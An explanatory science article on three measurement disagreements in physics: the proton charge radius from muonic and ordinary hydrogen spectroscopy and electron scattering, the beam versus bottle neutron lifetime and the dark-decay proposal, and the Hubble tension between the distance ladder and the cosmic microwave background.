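A proton has no sharp edge, so its radius needs a definition. Physicists describe the spread of its charge with the *electric form factor* $G_E(Q^2)$, which compares the proton's electrical effect on a passing particle with that of a point charge. $Q$ is the momentum that the two exchange. In a very gentle encounter the proton acts like a point and $G_E$ is 1. In harder collisions the spread of the charge matters and $G_E$ falls. The charge radius $r_p$ comes from the slope at zero momentum transfer:

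$$r_p^2 = -6\,\frac{dG_E}{dQ^2}\bigg|_{Q^2=0}$$

The proton's charge radius is defined by the slope of its electric form factor at zero momentum transfer. In a simple picture, it is the root-mean-square distance of the charge from the centre. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (Miller, 2026) points out that magnetic, weak or gravitational probes would give other radii. But spectroscopy and electron scattering both aim to measure the charge radius, so they should agree.

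### Why a heavier particle helps

The electron in a hydrogen atom has a small chance of being inside the proton, where it feels a weaker pull than a point charge would exert. This raises its energy slightly, but only in the spherical states that physicists label S. In P states the electron almost never comes near the centre. In units where Planck's reduced constant and the speed of light are 1, the shift is

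$$\Delta E = \frac{2\pi\alpha}{3}\, r_p^2\, |\psi(0)|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is about 1/137 and $|\psi(0)|^2$ is the probability density at the centre of the atom. The size of the orbit is inversely proportional to the particle's mass. Halving the orbit packs the same probability into an eighth of the volume, so the shift grows with the cube of the mass.

A muon is a short-lived particle like the electron but 207 times heavier. In *muonic hydrogen*, a muon replaces the electron. Miller rounds the mass ratio to 200 and calculates that the shift is 8 million times larger than in ordinary hydrogen. Allowing for the proton's motion lowers the effective ratio to 186 and the factor to about 6.4 million. For the 2S level, the second-lowest S state, the shifts for radii of 0.876 and 0.842 fm differ by 11 kilohertz (kHz) in ordinary hydrogen and by more than 70 million kHz in muonic hydrogen.

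### Two transitions for two unknowns

Spectroscopists measure the frequency of light that moves an atom from one level to another. To a good approximation, the energy of the S state with number $n$, expressed as a frequency, is

$$E(nS) \approx -\frac{R}{n^2} + \frac{L}{n^3}, \qquad L \approx (8172 + 1.56\,r_p^2)\ \text{MHz},$$

with $r_p$ in femtometres. $R$ is the Rydberg constant, which sets the overall scale of the levels. $L$ is the *Lamb shift* of the lowest level. Most of it comes from quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of light and charged particles, and only about 1.1 MHz from the size of the proton.

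Both $R$ and $r_p$ are unknown, so one transition is not enough. The frequencies of the 1S–2S and 2S–6P transitions are roughly

$$\nu_{1S-2S} = \tfrac{3}{4}R - \tfrac{7}{8}L, \qquad \nu_{2S-6P} = \tfrac{2}{9}R - \tfrac{1}{8}L.$$

Multiplying the first by 8/27 and subtracting it from the second removes $R$ and leaves $0.134\,L$. An error of 1 kHz in the 2S–6P frequency then becomes an error of 7.4 kHz in $L$ and 0.0028 fm in the radius. The muonic experiment avoids this complication by using the 2S–2P transition, where the main terms in $R$ cancel because both levels have $n = 2$.

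### No signal at the expected frequency

The CREMA collaboration ran the muonic experiment at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. It stopped muons in thin hydrogen gas, where about 1% of them formed atoms in the 2S state that lasted about a microsecond. A laser pulse then hit each atom. If the laser had the right frequency, the muon jumped to the 2P state and immediately fell to the lowest level, giving off an X-ray that detectors could record.

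According to Miller, the team saw nothing when it first tuned the laser to the frequencies expected from the larger radius, and found the resonance only after hastily readjusting the equipment. Its result could hardly have drifted towards the accepted value, because there was no signal near that value.

Publications quote anything from 3 to 7 sigma for the disagreement, because they compare different values:

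| Value from electrons (fm) | Value from muons (fm) | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| CODATA 2006: 0.8768 ± 0.0069 | 2010: 0.84184 ± 0.00067 | 5.0 |
| Hydrogen spectroscopy alone: 0.8758 ± 0.0077 | 2010: 0.84184 ± 0.00067 | 4.4 |
| CODATA 2010, with scattering: 0.8775 ± 0.0051 | 2013: 0.84087 ± 0.00039 | 7.2 |
| CODATA 2014: 0.8751 ± 0.0061 | 2013: 0.84087 ± 0.00039 | 5.6 |
| CODATA 2022 data without muons: 0.8529 ± 0.0043 | 0.84060 ± 0.00066 | 2.8 |

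CODATA left the muonic measurement out of its recommended values for 2010 and 2014 and has included it since 2018. For the 2022 adjustment, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the uncertainties of all 29 hydrogen and deuterium frequencies by a common factor because the frequencies were inconsistent. The recommended radius, 0.84075 ± 0.00064 fm, rests almost entirely on muonic data. Based on the data available by the end of 2022, the paper described the puzzle as "not yet over".

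### Whether the old average was too confident

Miller argues that the puzzle could have seemed smaller even in 2012. The hydrogen value of 0.8758 ± 0.0077 was an average of 15 results, most of which used the same 1S–2S frequency to eliminate the Rydberg constant. Miller considers its uncertainty too small because the average was calculated as if the results were independent. Three direct measurements of the 2S–2P transition, which don't need the Rydberg constant, gave 0.868 ± 0.022, only 1.2 sigma from the muonic value.

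However, a shared input matters only to the extent that it may be wrong, and physicists know the 1S–2S frequency to about 10 hertz. By the equations above, an error of that size would change the radius by about 0.00001 fm. *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations below 0.05 between the radii from recent hydrogen experiments, although nearly all of these use the 1S–2S frequency. That figure doesn't cover the older results, but the arithmetic is much the same for them.

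Miller may still be right that the old uncertainty was too small, but for a different reason. Many of the older experiments used two-photon transitions from 2S to levels such as 8S and 8D. The laser light shifts these levels, typically by 100 to 400 kHz (Bullis, Tavis and colleagues, 2026, *Precision Spectroscopy of 2S-nS Transitions in Atomic Hydrogen*). If about 14 kHz of that shift had been left uncorrected, in the same direction each time, it would account for the whole gap in radius. But nobody has shown that the older experiments had such an error.

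### Hydrogen results since 2017

Miller lists seven newer results from ordinary hydrogen. The last column compares each with the current muonic value, 0.84060 ± 0.00039 fm.

| Year and laboratory | Transition | Radius (fm) | Distance in sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Garching | 2S–4P | 0.8335 ± 0.0095 | −0.7 |
| 2018, Paris | 1S–3S | 0.877 ± 0.013 | +2.8 |
| 2019, Toronto | 2S–2P | 0.833 ± 0.010 | −0.8 |
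| 2020, Garching | 1S–3S | 0.8482 ± 0.0038 | +2.0 |
| 2022, Colorado | 2S–8D | 0.8584 ± 0.0051 | +3.5 |
| 2026, Garching | 2S–6P | 0.8406 ± 0.0015 | 0.0 |
| 2026, Colorado | 2S–8S, 9S, 10S | 0.8433 ± 0.0031 | +0.9 |

Miller averages the seven results to 0.843 ± 0.0013 fm and concludes that ordinary and muonic hydrogen no longer disagree. The average does agree with the muonic value, but the seven results still don't agree well with each other. Their Birge ratio is 1.9, meaning they scatter almost twice as much as their stated uncertainties predict, and the 2018 and 2022 results cause most of the excess. Enlarging the average's uncertainty to account for this scatter gives about 0.0023 fm. The average is then 1 sigma from the muonic value and still far below 0.875 fm.

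The Paris and Garching groups measured the same 1S–3S transition and got radii that differ by 2.1 sigma. An error in the theory would affect both equally, so if the difference is more than chance, it comes from the experiments.

### Finding the centre of a broad line

The 2S–6P result carries the most weight, so its errors matter most. *Physicists confirm proton radius is smaller than we thought* (Dumé, 2026) reports that this transition requires fewer corrections than two-photon transitions because it needs only one photon. But the spectral line is very broad. The Garching team had to find its centre to within 1/15,000 of its width, so even a slight asymmetry could mislead them.

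The Doppler effect was one source of error, because the light has a higher frequency for atoms moving towards the laser. The team sent hydrogen from a nozzle at 4.8 kelvin across two laser beams travelling in opposite directions, so that the shifts from the two beams cancelled. To check for any remaining shift, they sorted the atoms into 16 groups by speed, with averages from 65 to 253 metres per second, and extrapolated the frequency to zero speed. The slopes of frequency against speed were consistent with zero. The extrapolation contributes 0.43 kHz, most of the final uncertainty of 0.48 kHz.

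*Quantum interference* between two nearby 6P levels can also distort the line, by up to about 1% of its natural width of 3,900 kHz. The distortion depends on the direction of the emitted light, so the team collected light over a wide range of directions. They also set the laser's polarisation to an angle at which the distortion nearly vanishes. Finally, they measured the transitions to both levels and combined the results. Interference shifts the two transitions in opposite directions, so the combined result had a remaining shift of only 0.05 kHz.

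The two laser beams also formed a standing wave, with bright bands 205 nanometres apart. The atoms behave partly as waves spread over a comparable distance, so the bands diffracted them and made the line lopsided. The team simulated this effect and corrected the frequency by 1.15 ± 0.17 kHz. To test the simulation, they tilted the atomic beam by 12 milliradians. The simulation predicted a change of 4.21 ± 0.61 kHz, and they measured 4.32 ± 1.83 kHz. This agreement rules out a large error in the simulation, but the measurement is not precise enough to confirm the correction to 0.17 kHz.

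The difference between the two 6P levels gave another check, because theorists can calculate it without knowing the proton's radius. The measured and predicted values agreed, differing by 0.11 ± 0.97 kHz. In one internal check, however, changing the polarisation shifted the corrected frequency of one of the two transitions by 2.3 sigma, which the team attributes to random error.

The analysts worked with a secret offset added to the frequencies. Corrections they made after removing the offset changed the result by at most 0.01 kHz, and a second, independently written analysis confirmed the result. The measured radius lies 5.5 sigma from the CODATA 2014 value, and reaching that value would take a shift of 12 kHz. All the corrections specific to the experiment add up to 1.74 kHz, or about 0.005 fm in the radius, so the result would still favour the smaller radius even if every one of them were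 wrong.

### Why scattering depends on the extrapolation

In a scattering experiment, physicists fire electrons at hydrogen and count how many bounce off at each angle. From the counts they calculate $G_E$ at various values of $Q^2$, but they need its slope at $Q^2 = 0$, where no electron scatters. At $Q^2 = 0.1$ fm<sup>−2</sup>, the values of $G_E$ for the old and new radii differ by only 0.1%. At 1 fm<sup>−2</sup> the difference is ten times larger, but the curve bends, so the slope they infer at zero depends on the formula they fit to it.

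The two leading experiments, at Mainz in Germany and the PRad experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, disagree by 3 sigma:

| | Mainz (2010) | PRad (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $Q^2$ (fm<sup>−2</sup>) | about 0.1 to 26 | 0.005 to 1.25 |
| Radius (fm) | 0.879 ± 0.008 | 0.831 ± 0.014 |

Mainz had many overlapping sets of data with statistical uncertainties of 0.2% or less (Hague, 2025). PRad reached smaller scattering angles with a detector that needed no magnets, and its hydrogen flowed through a windowless target, so fewer electrons scattered off anything but hydrogen. It also counted electrons scattering off other electrons at the same time. QED predicts that rate very accurately, so the team could use it to calibrate the proton data.

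The form factors from the two experiments agree between 0.1 and 0.5 fm<sup>−2</sup> but differ at larger $Q^2$, so the disagreement isn't only about extrapolation. Kohl (2023) asks whether the corrections for radiation from the electrons are accurate enough. But Miller cites a 2020 reanalysis of the Mainz data that gives the small radius, so the choice of fit can matter as much as the measurements. Mohr and colleagues left scattering data out of the 2022 adjustment partly because physicists don't agree on how to analyse them.

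PRad-II, an upgraded version of the experiment, is designed to be about three times as accurate. In *Update on Ongoing PRad-II and X17 Search Experiments*, Gasparian (2026) reported in June that PRad-II had finished taking data and that first results were expected by the summer of 2027.

The MUSE experiment in Switzerland scatters electrons and muons of both charges in the same apparatus. Yaari (2026) reported in May, in *Multi-Lepton–Proton Scattering Measurements and the Proton Radius Puzzle*, that MUSE had recorded about 10 billion events but that the analysis was still blinded, so there is no radius yet. The collaboration plans to do some of the pre-unblinding checks in 2027. According to *Future Muon Physics Experiments* (2026), the design goal is an uncertainty below 0.01 fm, which would be enough to distinguish 0.84 fm from 0.88 fm but not to match the precision of spectroscopy.

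### New forces and missing terms

If muons and electrons interacted differently with the proton, experiments on the two kinds of hydrogen would measure different quantities, and both radii could be correct. Such a difference would violate *lepton universality*, the rule in the Standard Model of particle physics that electrons and muons differ only in mass. Theorists proposed new particles that act more strongly on muons. They had an extra reason to, because the muon's magnetism also differed from its predicted value, by almost 3 sigma, and one particle might explain both discrepancies.

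No one has found such a particle, and improved theory and measurements of the muon's magnetism now agree. Miller adds that a 4% difference in radius was too large for any new theory that stays consistent at high energies. The 2S–6P measurement, made with electrons, gave the same radius as the muonic measurements, which removed the reason for proposing a new force. A much weaker force is still possible, but any remaining difference in radius must be at least ten times smaller than the original. Miller notes that new theories could accommodate this more easily.

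Nuclear physicists suggested that the muon distorts the proton more than expected. The distortion occurs when the muon and proton exchange two photons, the first exciting the proton and the second returning it to its normal state. The proposed effect grows with the cube of the nuclear charge, so it should be eight times larger in muonic helium than in muonic hydrogen. Measurements of muonic helium ruled it out, as did experiments on electrons scattering from nuclei.

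A missing term in QED was harder to exclude. Such terms typically shrink as $1/n^3$, as the effect of the proton's size does, so in ordinary hydrogen a forgotten term would look like a different radius. Specialists rechecked the theory after 2010 and found nothing large enough. Maisenbacher and colleagues then tested the theory by experiment, using the muonic radius to predict the Lamb shift of ordinary hydrogen. The prediction was 8,172,744.1 ± 1.7 kHz, and they measured 8,172,744.1 ± 3.6 kHz. A missing term would have had to be more than 90 kHz to explain the CODATA 2014 radius. Errors in the theories of ordinary and muonic hydrogen could still cancel, but they would have to match very closely.

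The perfect agreement is partly luck, because a recent recalculation of one QED term would move the prediction by roughly the experimental uncertainty. Bullis and colleagues found that the recalculation raised their own value for the proton radius from 0.8422 to 0.8433 fm, a change that is only a small fraction of the original gap.

### A settled value and an unexplained error

The Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics' *Precision to the thirteenth decimal place* (2026) says the puzzle is resolved, and Miller agrees. They have good reason to think so about the value, because muonic hydrogen, the 2S–6P transition and the new Colorado measurements have different main sources of error and all give about 0.84 fm. But Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Experiments with hydrogen confirm fundamental quantum theory*, a statement about the same 2S–6P experiment, says it "remains unclear" how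 to explain the earlier discrepancy.

The new Colorado data show why the old error is hard to trace. Bullis and colleagues measured the 2S–8S frequency 4.4 times more precisely than the previous experiment. The two results differ by about 10 kHz, which is only 1.2 sigma because the older uncertainty was so large. For this transition, the entire gap between the old and new radii corresponds to about 14 kHz. An older result could therefore be wrong by most of the gap and still show no sign of a fault when checked on its own. The problem appeared only when CODATA averaged many such results and got a radius near 0.88 fm.

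The Colorado group's 2022 and 2026 values for the proton radius differ by about 2.5 sigma, and the discrepancy remains unexplained even though it is recent and well documented. The 2S–8D transition that the group used in 2022 is more sensitive to stray electric and magnetic fields than the 2S–8S transition, and its lines overlap in ways that the 2S–8S lines do not. Either could plausibly have introduced an error. Bullis and colleagues looked for a fault in the theory or an underestimated experimental effect that would explain the difference, but found neither.

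## Methods that count different events: the neutron lifetime

A neutron can last indefinitely inside a stable nucleus, but a free one decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 15 minutes on average. Physicists measure this lifetime in two ways. In a *bottle* experiment, they trap neutrons, wait, and count how many are left. In a *beam* experiment, they send neutrons through a chamber and count the decays. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives averages of 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds for bottles that hold neutrons with magnets and 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds for beams. The averages differ by 10.3 seconds, or 5.1 sigma. Either there is an error in the measurements or the two methods measure different quantities, which might happen if some neutrons disappear from the bottle without producing anything that a beam experiment counts.

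### Counting the survivors

If a bottle holds $N_0$ neutrons at the start, the number left after a time $t$ is

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\ln(N_1/N_2)},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the counts after storage times $t_1$ and $t_2$. Only the ratio of the counts matters. A detector that misses a tenth of the neutrons every time still gives the right lifetime.

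The neutrons must be *ultracold*, moving at less than about 8 metres per second, to be trapped. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New measurement of free neutron lifetime achieves world-record precision* (2025) describes the most precise experiment, UCNτ. Its trap resembles a bathtub lined with magnets, which keep the neutrons off the surface, while gravity keeps them from escaping over the top. After a set time, the team lowers a detector into the trap and counts the remaining neutrons. Five years of data gave a lifetime of 877.83 seconds, with an uncertainty below 0.3 seconds.

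The main danger is that neutrons leave the bottle without decaying, which makes the lifetime look too short. The rates of decay and loss add up:

$$\frac{1}{\tau_{\text{bottle}}} = \frac{1}{\tau_n} + \frac{1}{\tau_{\text{loss}}}$$

If the true lifetime were 888.1 seconds, a leak of one neutron in 76,000 each second would lower the measured value to 877.8 seconds. Bottles with solid walls lose some neutrons in collisions with the walls. Experimenters vary the shape of the trap to change the collision rate, then extrapolate to zero collisions, as *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) explains. Magnetic traps avoid these wall losses.

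Wall losses probably don't explain the gap. According to NIST, Anatoli Serebrov's group in Russia measured 878.5 ± 0.8 seconds in a storage vessel, which agrees with the result from UCNτ's magnetic trap. But the world average in 2005 was 885.7 ± 0.8 seconds, and it must have come mostly from bottle experiments, since the NIST beam result of that year had an uncertainty of 3.4 seconds. If the newer bottle results are right, some of the older ones were several seconds too long.

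### Counting the decays

In a beam experiment, $N$ neutrons are in the chamber at any moment on average, and they decay at a rate $R$. The lifetime is

$$\tau = \frac{N}{R}.$$

Now the experimenters need absolute numbers. If they miss 1% of the decays, the lifetime comes out about 9 seconds too long.

*Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap* (Caylor, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the NIST experiments count the protons from neutron decay. A neutron beam passes through a tube inside a strong magnet. When a neutron decays there, the magnetic field stops the proton from drifting sideways, and electrodes at about 800 volts stop it from leaving through the ends. Every few milliseconds the team lowers the voltage at one end, and the protons fly to a silicon detector. Some protons near the ends of the trap escape, so the team varies the trap's length to separate out this effect.

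To count the neutrons, the team passes the beam through a thin lithium deposit and detects the fragments produced when lithium nuclei capture neutrons. A slower neutron spends more time in the trap, so it is more likely to decay there. The lithium is also more likely to capture it, in the same proportion, so the team doesn't need to know the neutrons' speeds precisely, but it does need to know what fraction of them the lithium captures. Slides by Wietfeldt (2025), in *BL3*, show that the amount of lithium was the largest source of uncertainty in the 2005 result, at 2.2 seconds. A direct calibration of the neutron counter later changed the result from 886.3 ± 3.4 to 887.7 ± 2.2 seconds.

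This experiment carries about four fifths of the weight in the beam average, and an older experiment in France with a very similar design carries the rest. An error common to both designs would affect the whole average, and the stated uncertainty of 2.0 seconds would not include it.

### The share of unseen decays

A bottle experiment measures the total lifetime, however the neutrons decay. A beam experiment that counts protons measures only the rate of decays that yield a free proton. If a share $B$ of all decays does so,

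$$\tau_{\text{beam}} = \frac{\tau_n}{B}.$$

The two methods therefore measure the same quantity only if $B$ is 1. To reconcile the averages, the share of unseen decays would have to be

$$1 - B = 1 - \frac{877.8}{888.1} = 0.0116,$$

or about 1.2%, with an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points. The Standard Model does allow one kind of unseen decay, in which the proton and electron stay together as a hydrogen atom. But *Ultracold Neutron Properties of the Eljen-299-02D deuterated scintillator* (2020) gives its calculated share as 4 in a million, which would change the beam lifetime by less than 0.004 seconds.

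### The dark-decay proposal

*Dark Matter Interpretation of the Neutron Decay Anomaly* (Fornal and Grinstein, 2018) proposes that about 1% of neutrons decay into particles that nobody has yet detected, in which case both lifetimes would be correct.

The combined mass of these particles must be between 937.900 and 939.565 MeV, an energy unit that physicists also use for mass. The upper limit is the neutron's mass, and the range is less than 0.2% of it. If the particles weighed less than the lower limit, neutrons inside beryllium-9 could decay in the same way, but beryllium-9 is stable. Within this range, Fornal and Grinstein considered a dark particle accompanied by a photon, by an electron and a positron, or by a second dark particle.

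Physicists began to look for the visible products almost at once. In a review, Fornal (2023), in *Neutron Dark Decay*, describes the main searches:

- **Photons.** If the dark particle is stable enough to be dark matter, the photon's energy must be between 0.782 and 1.664 MeV. A team at Los Alamos searched this range within weeks and found nothing, which excluded a 1% share at 2.2 sigma. A heavier, unstable dark particle would leave less energy for the photon, and the search could have missed it.
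- **Electron–positron pairs.** Two experiments found none. The second excluded a 1% share unless the pair has almost no energy of motion.
- **Beryllium-11.** This unstable nucleus produced about 400 times more beryllium-10 than expected, which a dark decay might have explained. A later experiment detected enough protons to account for the excess by an ordinary decay. Then a reanalysis withdrew the original excess, so the two measurements now conflict.

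If a free neutron decayed only into dark particles, there would be nothing to detect. But helium-6 has two loosely bound neutrons, and if one decayed this way, the other could be released. *Search for a neutron dark decay in 6He* (2023) reports that a team in France found no sign of such released neutrons. In Fornal and Grinstein's model, this limits dark decays to roughly 1 in 100,000 free-neutron decays, about a thousand times fewer than needed to explain the lifetime discrepancy. The limit depends on the dark particle's mass and applies only if the particle is light enough for the decay to occur in helium-6.

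Neutron stars are another difficulty, because some of their neutrons would turn into dark particles and the mixture would resist gravity less well. Fornal reports that in the simplest models no neutron star could exceed 0.8 times the mass of the Sun, but astronomers have found some with twice the Sun's mass. Theorists can save the proposal by adding a force that makes the dark particles repel each other or repel neutrons. The original proposal did not include this force, but the force is not entirely ad hoc, because cosmologists had already suggested something similar for other reasons.

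The theory of ordinary neutron decay gives a further test. It predicts the lifetime from two other measured quantities:

$$\tau_\beta = \frac{4908.6\ \text{s}}{|V_{ud}|^2\,(1 + 3\lambda^2)}$$

$V_{ud}$, about 0.974, comes from the decays of certain nuclei, and $\lambda$ comes from the energies and directions of the particles that a neutron emits. The formula covers only ordinary decays, so if dark decays explain the gap, the formula should give the beam value. With $\lambda$ = 1.2764 from the PERKEO III experiment, the formula gives 879.3 ± 0.9 seconds, which is 4 sigma below the beam average and inconsistent with 1.2% of decays being dark.

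But with $\lambda$ = 1.2677 from another experiment, aSPECT, the same formula gives 889.3 ± 3.3 seconds. *Probing new physics with Neutron Beta Decay* (Fomin, 2026) notes that aSPECT and PERKEO III disagree at about 3 sigma. PERKEO III is more precise, so the evidence mostly favors the bottle lifetime. Still, this argument against dark decay relies on the PERKEO III value, and the disagreement with aSPECT is also unresolved.

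Dark decay now looks unlikely to explain the whole gap, though no single result rules out every version. Much rarer dark decays remain possible, as *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* (2025) points out, but they would not reconcile the two methods.

*Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) discusses another proposal in which the methods measure different things, this one based on timing. Beam experimenters observe neutrons no more than about 25 milliseconds after they leave the reactor, and bottle experimenters observe them minutes later. If some neutrons start in an excited state that decays more slowly, a beam would contain more of them than a bottle. But Silagadze calculates that if such a state existed, the early universe would have produced far too much helium.

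### An experiment that counts electrons

A group at J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan, kept the beam but counted electrons instead of protons. Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC*, cut the beam into bunches 40 centimetres long and sent them into a gas-filled chamber one metre long. An electron from a decay leaves a track in the gas. The gas also contains a little helium-3, which captures some of the neutrons and gives a different signal. The lifetime follows from the two counts:

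$$\tau_n = \frac{1}{\rho\,\sigma_0 v_0}\; \frac{S_{\text{He}}/\varepsilon_{\text{He}}}{S_\beta/\varepsilon_\beta}$$

$S_\beta$ and $S_{\text{He}}$ are the numbers of decays and captures, and each $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of those events that the chamber detects. $\rho$ is the density of helium-3, and $\sigma_0$ describes how readily helium-3 captures neutrons at the reference speed $v_0$. The analysts hid the answer from themselves until they had finalized the analysis, by changing $\rho$ by a random amount of up to 10%.

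Dark decays would lower this count too, because they produce no electrons, and the measured lifetime would be near 888 seconds. The group found 877.2 seconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.7 seconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 4 seconds. This agrees with the bottle experiments and is 2.3 sigma below the average from counting protons. Taken at face value, it suggests that the earlier beam experiments missed some protons. The Japanese group also measured the number of neutrons differently, so the earlier experiments may have overestimated that number as well.

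The result has a problem of its own. The group took data at two gas pressures, with an old and a new version of the device that cuts the beam into bunches:

| Gas pressure | Device | Lifetime (s) | Statistical uncertainty (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kPa | old | 870.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 kPa | new | 868.3 | 4.0 |
| 50 kPa | old | 868.2 | 7.7 |
| 50 kPa | new | 884.8 | 2.4 |

These values scatter more than they should ($\chi^2$ of 15.8 on 3 degrees of freedom), which would happen by chance about once in 800 times. Fuwa and colleagues have not found the cause. Wietfeldt asks in his slides whether an error depends on pressure, although the third row does not fit that idea very well. The most precise of the four values is also the closest to the beam average.

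Background could be involved. At the higher pressure, gamma rays from scattered neutrons added about 5% to the electron count, about four times what the group's simulations had predicted. A background of that size would shorten the measured lifetime by more than 40 seconds if left in, so the group had to subtract it accurately. Enlarging the statistical uncertainty by the Birge ratio of 2.3 reduces the disagreement with the proton counts from 2.3 sigma to about 1.8, which is still a weak hint that something is wrong with the proton experiments.

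Cosmology gives a similar hint. The amount of helium that formed just after the Big Bang depends on the neutron's lifetime, and *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) infers a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from that amount. This is 2.4 sigma below the value from counting protons, but it depends on a model of the early universe.

### Looking for the missing protons

A loss of about 1.2% of the protons in the older beam experiments would explain the gap. One possible cause is leftover gas in the trap. A proton can take an electron from a hydrogen molecule and escape as a neutral atom, leaving a charged molecule in its place.

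Caylor and colleagues looked for these charged molecules in the NIST apparatus and found that they made up as much as 5% of the trapped particles in some runs. But the detector counts them almost as reliably as protons, so with most detector settings they would have to make up about 13% of the trapped particles to change the measured lifetime by even 1 second. The older NIST data contained no sign of them, and in the worst case the effect would be 0.3 seconds. The team did not measure the gas pressure inside the trap directly, and it assumed that the cold walls had frozen out nearly every gas except hydrogen and helium. Its conclusion about hydrogen still seems sound, which leaves the supposed loss of protons without a known cause.

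### Changing one feature at a time

A *hybrid* experiment combines parts of both methods to find out which part matters. In UCNProBe, planned at Los Alamos, the team will store neutrons in a bottle, as in UCNτ, but count the electrons from their decays. *YAP:Ce scintillator as an absolute ultracold neutron detector* (2024) gives the experiment's target uncertainty as 1 to 2 seconds. *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* proposes the reverse, keeping neutrons with beam energies circulating between crystals and counting the survivors.

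Together the two kinds of hybrid could separate the main explanations:

| Cause of the gap | Electron count | Survivors in a crystal loop |
|---|---|---|
| Older beam experiments miscounted protons or neutrons | 878 s | 878 s |
| Bottles lose neutrons | 888 s | 888 s |
| Dark decays | 888 s | 878 s |

An electron count alone cannot distinguish dark decays from leaking bottles, because it would give 888 seconds in either case. The crystal loop could distinguish them if it reaches a precision of a few seconds and its own losses are well understood, but it has only been proposed so far.

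The next experiment to count decay electrons may be LiNA, the successor to the J-PARC experiment. Fuwa and colleagues expect its magnetic field to cut the background by a factor of 50. If LiNA measured a lifetime of 878 seconds with a total uncertainty of 1 second, the result would disagree with the present beam average by 4.5 sigma, and dark decay could no longer explain the gap.

NIST also continues to count protons. Its current experiment, BL2, has a target uncertainty of 1 second (Hoogerheide, Caylor and colleagues, 2021, *Progress on the BL2 beam measurement of the neutron lifetime*). As of November 2026, the newest beam result Silagadze discusses is still J-PARC's. Wietfeldt's schedule has a larger version, BL3, taking data from 2027 to 2029 and reaching an uncertainty below 0.3 seconds.

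If BL3 gives 878 seconds, the older beam results were wrong, even if nobody finds out why. Another result of 888 seconds would be harder to interpret, because BL3 uses the same kind of trap and could have the same error. But BL3 should trap protons more than 100 times faster than its predecessors, fast enough to reach a statistical uncertainty of 1 second in less than a day. The team can therefore repeat the measurement at different gas pressures and trapping times. If protons are escaping or reacting with gas, the measured lifetime should change with these conditions, whereas the share of dark decays should not.

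## Values linked only by a theory: the Hubble constant

Beam and bottle experiments both observe neutrons, though they may count different events. By contrast, one leading value of the Hubble constant comes from observations of nearby galaxies and the other from observations of the early universe. Only a theory of the 13.8 billion years in between connects the two values.

Space is expanding, so distant galaxies move away from us at a speed $v$ proportional to their distance $D$:

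$$v = H_0 D$$

The Hubble constant $H_0$ is the present rate of expansion of the universe. Values in this section are in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). Astronomers who measure the distances of galaxies get about 73.5. Cosmologists who start from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, get about 67.2. A galaxy 100 megaparsecs away should recede at 7,350 kilometres per second according to the first value and at 6,720 according to the second. The disagreement, known as the *Hubble tension*, is about 7 sigma.

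### The distance ladder

A galaxy's speed follows from its redshift $z$, the fraction by which its light has stretched on the way to us. Its distance is much harder to measure, because a faint object may be either dim or far away. As Li, Di Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *CosmoVerse Data Challenge*, explain, astronomers work outwards in three steps, or rungs:

1. They measure a few nearby distances by geometry. In the galaxy NGC 4258, for example, clouds of water vapour orbit a black hole and emit radio waves. Comparing the clouds' speeds with their apparent motion across the sky gives a distance of 7.58 ± 0.11 megaparsecs. Such galaxies are called *anchors*.
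2. They use the anchors to find the true brightness of certain stars, then look for the same stars in galaxies where a Type Ia supernova has exploded. *Cepheids* pulsate more slowly the brighter they are. Another method uses old red giants, which brighten until helium ignites in their cores, always at nearly the same brightness. This limit is the *tip of the red giant branch*.
3. These distances give the true brightness of Type Ia supernovae, which astronomers can see hundreds of megaparsecs away. At such distances the expansion of space matters far more than the galaxies' own motions.

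Astronomers express brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which brighter objects have lower numbers. If $M$ is the magnitude a supernova would have at a distance of 10 parsecs, and $a$ summarises the apparent magnitudes and redshifts of the distant supernovae, then

$$\log_{10} H_0 = \frac{M + 5a + 25}{5}.$$

With $M = -19.252$ and $a = 0.716$, this gives 73.4. The first two rungs are used only to determine $M$, and an error of 0.03 magnitudes in $M$ changes $H_0$ by about 1. For $H_0$ to be 67.2, the supernovae would have to be almost 0.2 magnitudes, or about 20%, brighter than the ladder indicates.

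### From the early universe to the present rate

The microwave background dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the hot gas that filled the universe had cooled enough for electrons and nuclei to form atoms. This event, called *recombination*, allowed light to travel freely. Sound waves had been moving through the gas until then. The distance they could cover by recombination, the *sound horizon*, set a typical size for the hot and cold spots we now see in the radiation.

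To get from these spots to $H_0$, cosmologists use the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM. It describes a universe containing ordinary matter, cold dark matter, radiation and a constant dark energy, written Λ. They compare two lengths:

$$\theta = \frac{r_s}{D}, \qquad r_s = \int_{z_*}^{\infty} \frac{c_s}{H(z)}\,dz, \qquad D = \int_0^{z_*} \frac{c}{H(z)}\,dz$$

Here $\theta$ is the typical angle of the spots, $r_s$ is the sound horizon, $D$ is the distance the light has travelled since recombination, at redshift $z_*$, $c_s$ and $c$ are the speeds of sound and light, and $H(z)$ is the expansion rate at each earlier time.

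The relative strengths of spots of different sizes give the densities of ordinary and dark matter. In the model, these densities determine the expansion rate before recombination and therefore the sound horizon, which is about 145 megaparsecs at today's scale. The observed angle of about 0.6 degrees then puts the spots about 13,900 megaparsecs away. Given the matter density, that distance requires a present expansion rate of about 67.2.

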